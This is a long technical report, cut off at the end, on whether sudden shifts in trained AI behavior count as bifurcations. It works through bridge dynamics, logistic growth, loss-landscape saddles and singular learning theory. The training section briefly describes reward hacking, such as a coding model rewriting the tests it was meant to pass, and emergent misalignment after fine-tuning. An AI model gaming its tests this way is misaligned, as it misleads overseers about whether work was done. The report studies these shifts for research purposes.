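# Whether sudden shifts in trained AI behavior are bifurcations

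## What a bifurcation is and what the framework requires

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's long-run states as some outside quantity passes a critical value. London's Millennium Bridge is a well-known engineering example. It stood nearly still under small crowds and swayed under large ones, with little intermediate swaying. Some changes in trained AI systems look similar. For example, a network that has only memorized its training examples starts, rather suddenly, to get new ones right, or a model that used to do its tasks begins to cheat on them. To count as bifurcations, these changes must meet the mathematical conditions for one as well as produce a similar curve. The bridge is useful for explaining those conditions because its engineers measured most of the relevant quantities.

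### The Millennium Bridge

The London Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, as many as 2,000 at a time. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an account in Ingenia by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, reports that the deck swayed sideways when a large crowd was walking and that the swaying died down when the crowd thinned or stopped. When the swaying was worst, people held on to the balustrades. The bridge closed on 12 June.

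Arup then had people walk on moving platforms in laboratories and crowds walk on the bridge itself. It found that the average sideways force from a walker was proportional to the deck's sideways velocity (F = kV, where k is a constant). Such a force pushes the deck in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy to the motion. Damping (friction, in the broad sense) removes energy, so each extra walker cancels a little of the bridge's damping.

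The critical number follows from setting the two against each other. A span sways in particular patterns, its modes, each with its own frequency f and effective mass M. Damping resists a mode with a force of 4πcfM times the velocity, where c is the damping ratio, the damping as a fraction of the amount that would just stop the span from oscillating at all. A walker at the middle of the span pushes with the full kV, and one near the ends, where the deck hardly moves, contributes next to nothing. For a crowd spread evenly along a span that sways in a single arc, the average contribution is k/2 per walker. The walkers win once Nk/2 exceeds 4πcfM, that is, once their number N exceeds

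N_L = 8πcfM / k.

Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give this result in a slightly more general form. They derive it from an equation in Arup's main technical paper, *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001), and propose k = 300 newton-seconds per metre for frequencies up to about 1.3 Hz. The formula doesn't include the amplitude of the sway because, as Low and Burnton point out, doubling the sway quadruples both the energy lost to damping and the energy the walkers put in, so their ratio doesn't change. N_L therefore marks where sway begins to grow, but the formula doesn't determine how large it gets.

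Arup also measured the critical number directly. Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes a test on the north span before it had any added dampers. People walked at the pace that matched the span's first sideways mode, and the organizers increased their number in steps. The deck's acceleration rose slowly until 166 people were walking, then rose so sharply that the organizers stopped the test. The span can hold perhaps 700 people, far more than the critical number, which explains why the bridge swayed on opening day.

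Taken alone, this is weaker evidence for the formula than it may seem, because Arup worked out k from crowd tests on this same bridge. The repair provides a more independent check. The damping of the original modes was typically 1% of critical or less, and Arup aimed for 15% to 20% in the sideways modes, which by the formula raises the critical number at least fifteenfold. Newland reports that 2,000 people walked over the modified bridge three times at different speeds in January 2002, and that the accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the permitted limits. The test confirmed that the old threshold no longer applied, but it could not locate the new one.

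The explanation of why walkers add energy has held up less well than the formula. Arup supposed that people fall into step with the moving deck. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue instead that walkers who keep their own uncoordinated rhythms on average push the deck in the direction it is moving as they try to keep their balance. On their account, falling into step is a consequence of the sway, and the critical number of walkers is −c₀/σ, where c₀ is the bridge's damping coefficient and σ, a negative number, is the average amount each walker adds to it. Czaplewski and Bocian (2025), in *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading*, treat it as settled that synchronization is neither the dominant mechanism nor a necessary one. The energy balance still holds because it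 depends only on the size of each walker's contribution, not on how it arises. A threshold formula can therefore work even when the explanation for it is wrong, and the same could be true of one proposed for a neural network.

### State, control parameter, stability

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that evolve by themselves. For the bridge, these are the sideways position and velocity of the deck. A *control parameter* is a quantity that someone holds fixed or changes slowly from outside and that affects the state's stability, here the number of walkers. A long-run state is *stable* if the system returns to it after any small disturbance. With fewer than 166 walkers, the bridge at rest is stable, and a wobble set off by a gust of wind dies away. Above that number, rest is still a possible state because a perfectly motionless deck would stay motionless, but it is unstable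 because small movements grow. The *threshold* is the value of the control parameter at which stability changes, here 166 walkers.

If r is the amplitude of the sway and r′ is its rate of change, the energy balance above gives r′ = μr for a small sway, where μ = k(N − N_L)/4M. The sway shrinks exponentially when μ is negative and grows exponentially when μ is positive. Each person who steps on to the bridge raises μ by the same small amount, and the behavior changes only because μ changes sign.

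Recovery therefore also slows as the threshold approaches. A disturbance takes about 1/|μ| units of time to fade, which is ten units at μ = −0.1 and a hundred at μ = −0.01. This is called *critical slowing down*, and some forecasting methods test for it. An observer who watches only the size of the sway, and not how fast it fades, gets much less warning. This is why Arup's engineers concluded in Ingenia that a bridge's good behavior under smaller crowds is no guide to what it will do at the critical number of people.

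### Soft onset and hard onset

Exponential growth cannot go on forever, and on the bridge it stopped when people could no longer walk normally. The equation needs more terms to describe where growth ends, and near a threshold the simplest ones allowed are usually enough. Swaying left is no different from swaying right, so the r² term drops out and the next candidate is an r³ term, whose sign determines what follows.

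If the cubic term opposes growth, then with suitable units

r′ = μr − r³.

The long-run states are the values of r at which r′ is zero. For negative μ, the only one is r = 0, and it is stable. For positive μ, r = 0 is unstable and a new stable state exists at r = √μ. The amplitude therefore grows continuously from zero, reaching 0.1 at μ = 0.01 and 0.2 at μ = 0.04. This is called *soft onset*, although the square root rises steeply at the start. The first 0.01 of μ past the threshold raises the amplitude from 0 to 0.1, while the next 0.01 adds only about 0.04, so the onset can look like a jump on a coarse plot.

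If the cubic term assists growth, something else has to stop it, and the next term that respects the symmetry is the fifth power:

r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵.

Setting r′ to zero gives r = 0 again, or r² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ))/2. At μ = 0 the nonzero solution is r = 1, so a system that stayed at rest while μ rose to zero has no small-amplitude state to move to and jumps to r = 1. This jump is called *hard onset*. If μ is then lowered past zero, the system stays in the large state, which is still stable and shrinks only a little in amplitude. The expression under the square root reaches zero at μ = −1/4, where r is about 0.71. Below μ = −1/4 the large state no longer exists, and the system falls back to rest.

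| μ | Soft onset, either direction | Hard onset, μ rising from −0.3 | Hard onset, μ falling from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0 | jumps to 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The last two columns differ at μ = −0.1 and μ = −0.2 because of *hysteresis*, which means that the long-run state depends on history, so returning the control parameter to its old value may not restore the old state. If an operator saw the jump at μ = 0 and went back to μ = −0.1, the system would still be at 0.94. To undo the jump, she would have to lower μ below −1/4.

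When μ is between −1/4 and 0, a large enough disturbance can also make the system jump, even though μ has not reached the threshold. The smaller solution for r² in this range is an unstable state. At μ = −0.1 it lies at r = 0.34, so disturbances below that size die away and larger ones carry the system up to r = 0.94. *Subcritical Pitchfork Bifurcation*, a set of course notes by team-ocean, likewise describes the rest state in this range as stable to small perturbations but not to large ones. Tests that use only small disturbances would miss this danger.

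It is unclear whether the Millennium Bridge had a soft or a hard onset. The sway rose suddenly at 166 walkers, but exponential growth looks sudden in either case, and the test ended before the sway could level off. On opening day the movement died down when crowds thinned, which is consistent with soft onset, though nobody counted people as they left. However, Low and Burnton report that with more than N_L people on the deck the sway did not always start at once. It seemed to need a trigger, possibly wind, as if walkers ignored movements below a certain size. That is closer to the watershed of the hard case than to the soft equation, in which any disturbance grows once μ is positive, but slow growth from a very small disturbance would look much the same. Since the question remains open for one of the most closely studied footbridges in the world, we should have modest expectations for neural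 networks, where exact answers come only from much simpler models.

### Kinds of bifurcation

Four kinds matter for what follows.

- In a *saddle-node* bifurcation a stable and an unstable long-run state meet and vanish, as the large state does at μ = −1/4 above.
- In a *pitchfork* bifurcation a symmetric state loses stability where a mirror-image pair of states branches off from it, as when a ruler squeezed from its ends bows to one side or the other.
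- In a *Hopf* bifurcation a steady state gives way to self-sustained oscillation, which is what happened on the bridge.
- In a *flip* bifurcation, which needs a system that moves in discrete steps, a steady state gives way to alternation between two values on successive steps.

The two amplitude equations apply to both pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations, with r as a position in the first and the size of an oscillation in the second. Lecture notes from Florida State University give the same square-root law for the amplitude of a new oscillation. Lab notes on the Hopf bifurcation by numericjungle (2026) add a fifth-power term and get the same loop of a jump and a delayed return.

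### What the framework requires

This kind of explanation carries over from bridges to AI only if the AI system has a smooth control parameter, a steady source of energy, and a few dominant modes.

The control parameter must stay constant, or change slowly, while the state settles. The number of walkers on the bridge changes slowly enough, since one more walker among 166 changes it by 0.6%, and crowds build up over minutes while the deck swings about once a second. The parameter must also affect stability, so that a particular value separates decay from growth. If a quantity jumps, or changes as fast as the state does, there may be no specific value at which the old state became unstable.

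The bridge keeps swaying because the walkers replace the energy that damping removes in each cycle. When they stop walking, the motion dies. Self-sustained oscillation, and so the Hopf bifurcation, requires an energy source like this, but bifurcations in general do not. For example, when r is a position, r′ = μr − r³ describes a ball creeping downhill in a landscape of height −μr²/2 + r⁴/4. As μ rises past zero, the one valley becomes two, and the ball ends up somewhere new without any outside energy. An AI system with no equivalent of the walkers could therefore still undergo a pitchfork or saddle-node bifurcation, but the bridge would be the wrong model for it.

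The framework requires a few modes to dominate, which allows a single equation in r to describe a structure with countless moving parts. Near a threshold, disturbances fade quickly along most directions of motion, but one or two directions have become marginally stable and govern what follows. Center-manifold reduction isolates these directions. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, write the result as a steady state, plus an amplitude multiplied by a fixed direction, plus a remainder that is guaranteed to be small only close to both the threshold and the steady state. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol is an example with two modes. According to Belykh and colleagues, crowds during a balloon festival set off two of its sideways modes at once, neither of them tuned to the average walking pace.

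### Training, and the difference between a threshold and an onset time

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, of which a large language model has billions. Training adjusts them so as to lower the *loss*, a number that measures the network's error on a set of examples. The usual method is *gradient descent*. At each step the computer finds the direction in which the loss falls most steeply and moves the weights a short way along it:

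new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. *Reinforcement learning* works from scores instead of model answers. The system attempts a task, a program or another model rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely.

Researchers have reported abrupt changes under both methods, and three of them recur in this debate. *Grokking* is sudden generalization long after the network has fitted its training data. *Reward hacking* is earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured instead of doing the task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests its program was supposed to pass. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as code with deliberate security holes. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small, specialized dataset.

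In all three, the weights are the natural choice of state because they change during training. Hazelden and Shea-Brown instead study recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves at each time step. Here the activity is the state, and the weights are parameters that its stability depends on. In one of their small networks, a sharp drop in the loss coincides with a pitchfork bifurcation in the activity. Weights can therefore be the state in one analysis and the source of the control parameter in another, so a claim that a network "went through a bifurcation" is incomplete if the role of the weights is left unspecified.

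A threshold is a value of a control parameter, such as 166 walkers on the bridge, whereas an *onset time* is the training step at which a behavior becomes common by some stated criterion. The equivalent of an onset time on the bridge would be the minute at which people first noticed the sway. The two are easy to confuse in training because published curves usually plot training steps on the horizontal axis and show a sharp rise somewhere in the middle, so they look like graphs of behavior against a control parameter.

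The amplitude equation shows that the time of onset can vary widely while the threshold stays the same. With μ fixed at 0.1, already past the threshold of zero, a disturbance of 0.0001 grows as r′ = μr while r is small, and takes about 46 units of time to reach 0.01. With μ fixed at 0.01, the same growth takes about 460. If onset is defined as r = 0.01, it comes ten times later in the second run, and a smaller initial disturbance would delay it further. An observer with only the curve would see a long quiet stretch and then a rise, and might reasonably suppose that something had crossed a critical value when the rise began. But μ did not change during either run, and the rest state was unstable from the start.

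## Sudden changes that need no bifurcation

An unstable state can look stable for a long time if little disturbs it. Some abrupt changes in training may be departures from such a state, with no threshold crossed when the change appeared. Others may come from how researchers measure a behavior, or from a change in which solution fits the data best.

### Logistic growth of a behavior

Suppose a model in reinforcement learning can do a task honestly or by a shortcut, and let p be the share of attempts in which it takes the shortcut. If the shortcut earns more reward, a simple equation for its spread is

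p′ = rp(1 − p),

where r is now the reward advantage of the shortcut (in the amplitude equations it was the size of the sway). The growth is nearly exponential while p is small and slows as p nears 1. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by exactly r per step. A model that starts at p = 0.0001 has log-odds of −9.2, so with r = 0.1 it takes about 92 steps to reach zero, where half of all attempts use the shortcut. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 44 steps.

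The equation follows from a standard training rule when a single adjustable number θ, the *logit*, sets the probability of taking the shortcut, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the honest method earns R on average and the shortcut earns R + r, the expected reward is R + rp. Its slope with respect to θ is rp(1 − p), because p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p). The training rule, called the *natural policy gradient*, divides this slope by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in θ alters the probabilities of the two behaviors. Here the Fisher information is also p(1 − p), so with the learning rate set to 1, θ grows at the constant rate r, and p′ = p(1 − p)θ′ = rp(1 − p).

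Plain gradient ascent skips the division. Then θ′ = rp(1 − p), and

p′ = rp²(1 − p)².

The extra factor of p matters a lot when a behavior is rare, because the behavior then contributes little to the average reward and so produces only a small slope.

| Share of attempts using the shortcut | Step, natural policy gradient | Step, plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 99,092 |
| 10% | 70 | 100,041 |
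| 50% | 92 | 100,174 |
| 90% | 114 | 100,307 |

Both columns start from p = 0.0001 with r = 0.1. Under plain gradient ascent, the behavior is still at about 0.02% after 50,000 steps. Around step 100,000, it goes from 10% to 90% in 266 steps, which is about a quarter of one percent of the run so far. This would look like a vertical jump on a plot of the whole run, even though nothing in particular happened at that point to cause it.

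Both equations have a bifurcation at r = 0. If r is negative the shortcut dies out, and if r is positive it takes over. An experimenter would find the bifurcation by comparing runs with different values of r, because a run with r fixed at 0.1 never passes through it. The threshold again doesn't determine the onset time, which differs more than a thousandfold between the two rules. If the model starts at 0.00001 instead, the natural policy gradient needs 23 more steps, while plain gradient ascent needs about 900,000 more.

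Real training matches neither equation exactly. A large model has many weights that affect both behaviors, and the reward advantage may change as the model improves. The equations also describe averages. If a training step uses 100 attempts, a behavior with p = 0.0001 appears about once every 100 steps, so chance strongly affects when it starts to spread in a particular run. Measured onsets of reward hacking, covered later in this report, are a better guide to timing. The logistic curve is useful as a warning that sudden changes can arise under very simple conditions.

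### Leaving a saddle

The same equation appears in ordinary supervised training, where a network learns from example answers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a network with one hidden layer whose units only add up their weighted inputs. Such a network can compute only a linear function, but its training is nonlinear because the two layers of weights multiply each other.

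With uncorrelated inputs and suitably aligned initial weights, the learning splits into independent modes, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. Let s be the strength of that link in the data, and let a and b be the strengths with which the first and second layers carry it. Then

τa′ = b(s − ab) and τb′ = a(s − ab),

where τ is one over the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab, which is how much of the link the network has learned, obeys τu′ = 2u(s − u). Writing u as a fraction of s turns this into the logistic equation with r = 2s/τ.

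The point a = b = 0 is a *saddle*, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A disturbance with b = −a fades, while one with b = a grows. A network with small initial weights therefore stays near the saddle for a long time and then leaves it quickly. It learns stronger links first. For links of strength 2, 1 and 0.5, each starting at u = 0.000001, the network reaches half of the final strength at 3.6τ, 6.9τ and 13.1τ, so the total loss falls in steps separated by flat stretches. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning because the network is near another saddle during each flat stretch.

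Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on a dataset of 32 input patterns. It gave a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, which do not satisfy the alignment condition. It also gave a reasonable approximation for a nonlinear network on the same task, but they warned that this result probably depends on the problem.

The loss surface stays the same throughout training. All its saddles were unstable before the first step, and the network is slow to move away from them. Like r, s has a threshold, which is 0 in this network and becomes positive with a penalty on large weights. But s is a property of the data, and it doesn't change while the loss drops.

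### Ghost points in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are harder to judge because their activity has its own stability. Hazelden and Shea-Brown found a sharp drop in loss that came with a pitchfork bifurcation in that activity, but *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) describes an equally sharp drop without any bifurcation.

Their simplest model has one activity variable κ and one trainable number, here written g:

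κ′ = g + κ².

When g is negative, there are two resting points, which vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation at g = 0. When g is just above zero, there are none, but the activity still moves slowly through the region where they used to be, called the *ghost*. The activity takes about π/(2√g) units of time to get through, so a small positive g works as a timer.

The task is to keep an output off for a time T and then switch it on, so the best g is π²/(4T²). Dinc and colleagues started training at ten times this value, with T = 100. There, the output switches on far too early and the loss is about 68 out of a possible 100. The slope of the loss is proportional to g^(−3/2), so it steepens as g falls, and each training step makes the next one larger. Integrating their formula for the gradient at their learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a loss that is still around 34 at epoch 1,500 (an epoch is one update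 in this model) and reaches zero about 35 epochs later. Their simulation also showed an abrupt fall around epoch 1,500. The value of g stayed positive throughout, so the activity never underwent a bifurcation.

A recurrent network of 100 neurons, trained on the same kind of task at a low learning rate, again improved suddenly with a ghost but no bifurcation. A higher learning rate pushed the network through a saddle-node bifurcation, after which it had almost no gradient and stopped learning. Together with the pitchfork result, this means that the shape of the loss curve cannot show whether a bifurcation occurred, even in very small recurrent networks. To find out, researchers have to locate the resting points of the network's activity and check whether their number or stability changed.

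### Metrics that turn gradual change into a jump

A sudden rise may also come from how a task is scored. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a task requires 50 tokens in a row to be right, and each is right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then q⁵⁰, which rises from 0.5% to 60% as q goes from 0.90 to 0.99. A plot of only perfect answers would therefore show an ability appearing suddenly, even though q improved only modestly.

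Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) against the claim that large language models have *emergent abilities*, which are absent in small models and appear suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. They admitted that the independence assumption is false but found that it matched the data well enough. When GPT-3 family models did arithmetic, scores for exact answers jumped with model size, while a score that counts wrong tokens improved smoothly on the same outputs. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also reviewed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

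The argument concerned model size but also applies to training steps. It doesn't show that every jump is an artifact. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results for partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, scored by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. All three measures began to improve once the pre-training loss fell below about the same value. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, that still jump under continuous metrics. It also criticizes the test for emergence used in the BIG-Bench review, under which four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing a jump. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats the question as contested.

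These replies weaken the claim that emergence is a mirage, but they give little support to the claim that it is a bifurcation. The pre-training loss is a result of training rather than a parameter held fixed from outside, so a tipping point in the loss is not a threshold in the sense used here. Using a continuous metric also doesn't rule out logistic growth, in which p itself rises continuously but abruptly.

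Hong and Hong (2025) face the same difficulty in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a language model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and found that average word length, vocabulary diversity and several other statistics changed abruptly at about the same point in training. They infer a genuine reorganization because the measures are continuous and move together. But all the measures come from the same generated text, so we would expect them to move together anyway if the share of well-formed words rose along a logistic curve.

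*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On an addition task, their scores fall into two clusters, good and bad, even under a continuous metric. Slow escape from a single unstable state can also produce two clusters, without two stable states. For example, suppose two runs of plain gradient ascent with r = 0.1 start at p = 0.00009 and p = 0.00011. At step 100,000, the first uses the shortcut in about 0.1% of attempts and the second in 99.9%. Both are on their way to 100%, and the clusters would merge after another 12,000 training steps.

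### Changes of preferred solution

The phrase "phase transition" has a precise meaning in *singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Neural networks are such models. A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one setting. It spreads probability over all of them and gives more to those that fit the data. For a group of similar settings (one "solution"), the probability is highest where the following quantity, the free energy, is lowest:

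nL + λ ln n.

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the loss of the best setting in the group. The *local learning coefficient* λ measures how precisely the weights must be tuned. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means the weights can vary more without raising the loss much. With few examples, a solution with a smaller λ can be favored despite a worse fit. As n grows, nL outgrows λ ln n, and the solution with the better fit is favored.

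Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out one such crossing exactly. Their network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then estimates the inputs from those numbers. Its weights, drawn as arrows in a plane, can form a pentagon, which represents five of the inputs, or a hexagon, which represents all six.

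| Solution | Loss L | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's free energy minus the pentagon's is −0.02055n + 1.5 ln n. At n = 100 examples this is about +4.9, which favors the pentagon. It reaches zero near n = 445, beyond which it favors the hexagon. Chen and colleagues add a constant of 2.75, which moves the crossing to n = 601, because their prior, the distribution the learner starts from, favors small weights and the hexagon needs larger ones. When they drew samples from the Bayesian distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. The change is quite sharp. By the formula with the constant included, the odds go from about six to one for the pentagon at n = 500 to about six to one for the hexagon at n = 700.

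However, the pentagon has the same loss and the same surroundings at n = 601 as before, apart from random variation in the data, so nothing new makes a network there move. The hard-onset equation r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵ also shows how the preferred state can change while both states remain stable. If we picture its states as valleys in a landscape, as with the ball in the pitchfork example, rest and the large state are equally deep at μ = −3/16, and a preference for the deeper valley would switch there. Without noise, a ball stays in its valley as μ passes this value. With enough noise, it eventually crosses the ridge between the valleys, after a wait that depends on the ridge's height.

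Ordinary training may therefore never make the switch. Chen and colleagues say that the two kinds of transition need not be related, and they had not seen the change from pentagon to hexagon in gradient-based training, though it may just be very rare. They did see other changes, such as one from a four-sided arrangement to the pentagon. The predicted crossing for that change is at about 380 examples, but the training set had 1,000 from the start. The preference had therefore switched before training began, and the switch cannot explain why the loss dropped when it did. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every transition seen in training has a Bayesian transition behind it. If that is right, the theory would help predict which changes to expect, but not when they would happen during training.

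Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, make the same distinction for grokking. In their account, λ determines whether the memorizing or generalizing solution is preferred, while the training dynamics determine when the network moves from one to the other. They derive formulas for λ in small networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They don't treat the number of examples as a stand-in for training time, because grokking happens on a fixed dataset. Both solutions fit that dataset about equally well, so the nL terms nearly cancel, and the generalizing solution should be preferred throughout training because its λ is smaller.

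Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the size of the preference, measured as the drop in free energy, predicts the length of the wait. In the 168 of 500 runs that grokked, the two were related in the direction he expected, but the fit was weak. In the toy model with polygons, the sign of the relation depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive. We would expect such results if the wait depends on the ridge, because the drop in free energy compares only the two valleys. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work.

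### Observations that would point to a bifurcation

In grokking, a delay followed by a sharp improvement is weak evidence about the mechanism. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) similarly argues that sharp reorganization and slow dynamics do not automatically imply one specific kind of transition. Most of the alternatives can be tested, but the tests need more than a single training curve.

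The easiest test is to change the metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists across different metrics, subsets of the data and prompts, and whether an internal mechanism changes with it. If the jump disappears when researchers score token probabilities, the underlying change was probably gradual. Even if it remains, it may follow a logistic curve, which requires no bifurcation.

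A stronger test uses copies of the model saved during the flat period before the rise. If the old behavior is still stable, a small push toward the new one should fade, and it should fade more slowly in copies saved closer to the threshold. If the old behavior was unstable all along, the push should make the rise start earlier. In the logistic example, raising p from 0.0001 to 0.001 moves the halfway point from step 92 to step 69. The push has to be in the right direction, because near a saddle some disturbances fade even though the state is unstable.

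Researchers can also freeze the suspected control parameter. Suppose they think reward hacking began because the shortcut's advantage grew as the model became more skilled. They could hold the advantage at its value from before the shift, for instance by adjusting the reward, and keep training. If the behavior still takes over, the later growth of the advantage was unnecessary. If the behavior dies out when the advantage is held below some value and spreads when it is held above that value, they have located a threshold. The runs need to be long because slow growth can look like stability in a short run. At r = 0.01, the logistic model takes 921 steps to reach the halfway point. For a change of preferred solution, the equivalent test is to start networks in each solution on both sides of the predicted crossing. If the networks all stay in the solutions they started in, only the preference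 has changed.

Plotting the log-odds of a behavior instead of its frequency also helps. Under the natural policy gradient, a fixed advantage gives a straight line from the first step. If the advantage starts out negative and turns positive, the log-odds fall and then rise, with their lowest point at the crossing. For example, let r climb steadily from −0.05 by 0.001 per step, with p again starting at 0.0001. Here r crosses the threshold at step 50, but the behavior doesn't reach half of all attempts until about step 195, so someone looking for the cause at step 195 would be looking too late. The crossing is hard to detect by counting, because p is only about 0.00003 at that point and estimating it to within 10% would take over three million attempts. Measuring the model's probability of producing a known example of the shortcut takes much less computation, but it tracks only one version of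 the behavior.

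## Whether AI has a smooth control parameter

Researchers can hold a suspected control parameter constant only if the system has one. On the Millennium Bridge, the number of walkers was easy to identify as the control parameter because the organizers set it, while the deck moved by itself. Whether AI has a control parameter depends on which system we mean, and people describe at least five as having tipping points.

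| System | What evolves by itself | What someone can hold fixed or change slowly |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The weights | The data, the reward, errors in grading, the learning rate |
| The minimum of the loss | Nothing, but the minimum moves when the settings change | The amount of data, the penalty on large weights |
| The activity inside a trained network | The hidden activations | The weights, and through them the amount of training |
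| A conversation | The text so far | The instructions, the randomness of the replies |
| A family of models of growing size | Nothing, because each model has its own training run | The number of weights |

Training tends to settle at a minimum of the loss, so a minimum that splits or vanishes should change where a run ends up. The length of a conversation grows by itself, so it is more like time than a parameter that can be adjusted, although some threshold calculations treat it as a slowly varying parameter.

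### Training time

Training time cannot be a control parameter for the weights because it is the time variable over which they change. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*. They study a recurrent network that stores patterns as resting points of its activity, so that its activity settles at a stored pattern when it receives a distorted one. Learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. The activity of the 81 neurons and the 3,240 distinct weights all change during learning, so they all belong to the state. The remaining quantities, such as the speed of learning, stay fixed, so the system has no bifurcations, which by definition require a parameter to change.

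They solve this by separating the time over which the network learns from the time over which its activity settles. They freeze the weights at learning time t, remove the input and find where the activity settles, then repeat this for many values of t. This makes t a control parameter for the activity, because t determines all 3,240 weights. At t = 6.5, a pitchfork bifurcation destabilizes the state of no activity and creates two new resting points. Saddle-node bifurcations add two more stable resting points at t = 22.9 and another four at about t = 35.9. Bifurcations can also destroy memories. The network had a separate memory of the fifth of its six training patterns at t = 500 but had lost it by t = 2,000.

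The same approach explains some jumps in the training loss. Consider a single unit whose activity follows z(t) = az(t − 1) + h, where a is a weight. If a is between 0 and 1, the activity settles at a resting value of h/(1 − a). With h = 1, the resting value is 10 at a = 0.9 and 100 at a = 0.99, and its slope with respect to a rises from 100 to 10,000. As a approaches 1, the resting value grows without bound. A tiny change in a near 1 therefore greatly changes the activity, and so the loss.

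Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, proved that the gradient of the loss explodes in this way for a class of recurrent networks of any size, whose units output zero for negative inputs and rise in a straight line for positive ones. At a different bifurcation, where a resting point meets the boundary at which a unit switches on, the gradient vanishes instead. They also trained a network with 272 adjustable parameters on voltage recordings from a rodent brain cell. After the network had learned to produce realistic spikes, training took it across a bifurcation where the gradient explodes. Its activity then diverged towards minus infinity, and the loss jumped.

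This is much better evidence than a sharp curve alone, because Eisenmann and colleagues located the resting points and cycles on both sides of the jump. They also showed that generalized teacher forcing can prevent the jump by replacing a fraction α of the network's activity at each step with values inferred from the data. In the one-unit example, this changes the multiplier from a to (1 − α)a, which stays below 1 as long as α is greater than 1 − 1/a. They proved a similar condition for the full network.

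Large language models are harder to treat this way because they are transformers, which pass the activations for each token through a fixed stack of layers, with no ongoing activity afterward that could settle. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats depth in the stack as time and the training step as the control parameter. At each layer, it measures how far a document's average activations lie from those of other documents, and in how many directions the activations vary within the document. In eight trained models, these two numbers settled in a small region as documents passed through the layers, but in most of 156 networks with random weights, they drifted away from it.

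Song and colleagues then examined 19 copies of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, saved during training. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer measurements inside the region rose from almost none to the vast majority. Their inertia coefficient, which measures how much of one layer's change carries over into the next, fell to near zero over the same steps. They interpret these changes as a phase transition.

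However, they had no copy between those two steps, so the change may have taken up to 256 steps. Logistic growth from 1% to 99% fits in that interval if r is at least 0.036. Each measurement also counts as either inside or outside a region, so the share inside would jump even if the documents drifted smoothly across the border together. The inertia coefficient has no such border, so its drop is better evidence of a rapid change.

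The measurement closest to stability is the contraction rate, the rate at which neighboring paths converge from one layer to the next. It was about zero early in training and later turned positive without a jump. This is consistent with a bifurcation, in which stability passes smoothly through zero even when behavior changes suddenly. But the rate was only about 0.011 per layer in the eight trained models, so a deviation would keep 59% of its size after 48 layers, the depth of the deepest model. The models have far too few layers to reach a long-run state, so "bifurcation" applies only loosely.

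### The amount of training data

Dataset size is a better candidate, because an experimenter can choose it and hold it fixed for a whole run. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a theory of grokking around it in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They suppose that a network contains two competing circuits (internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers), one that memorizes the training examples and one that generalizes. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favors the circuit that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights.

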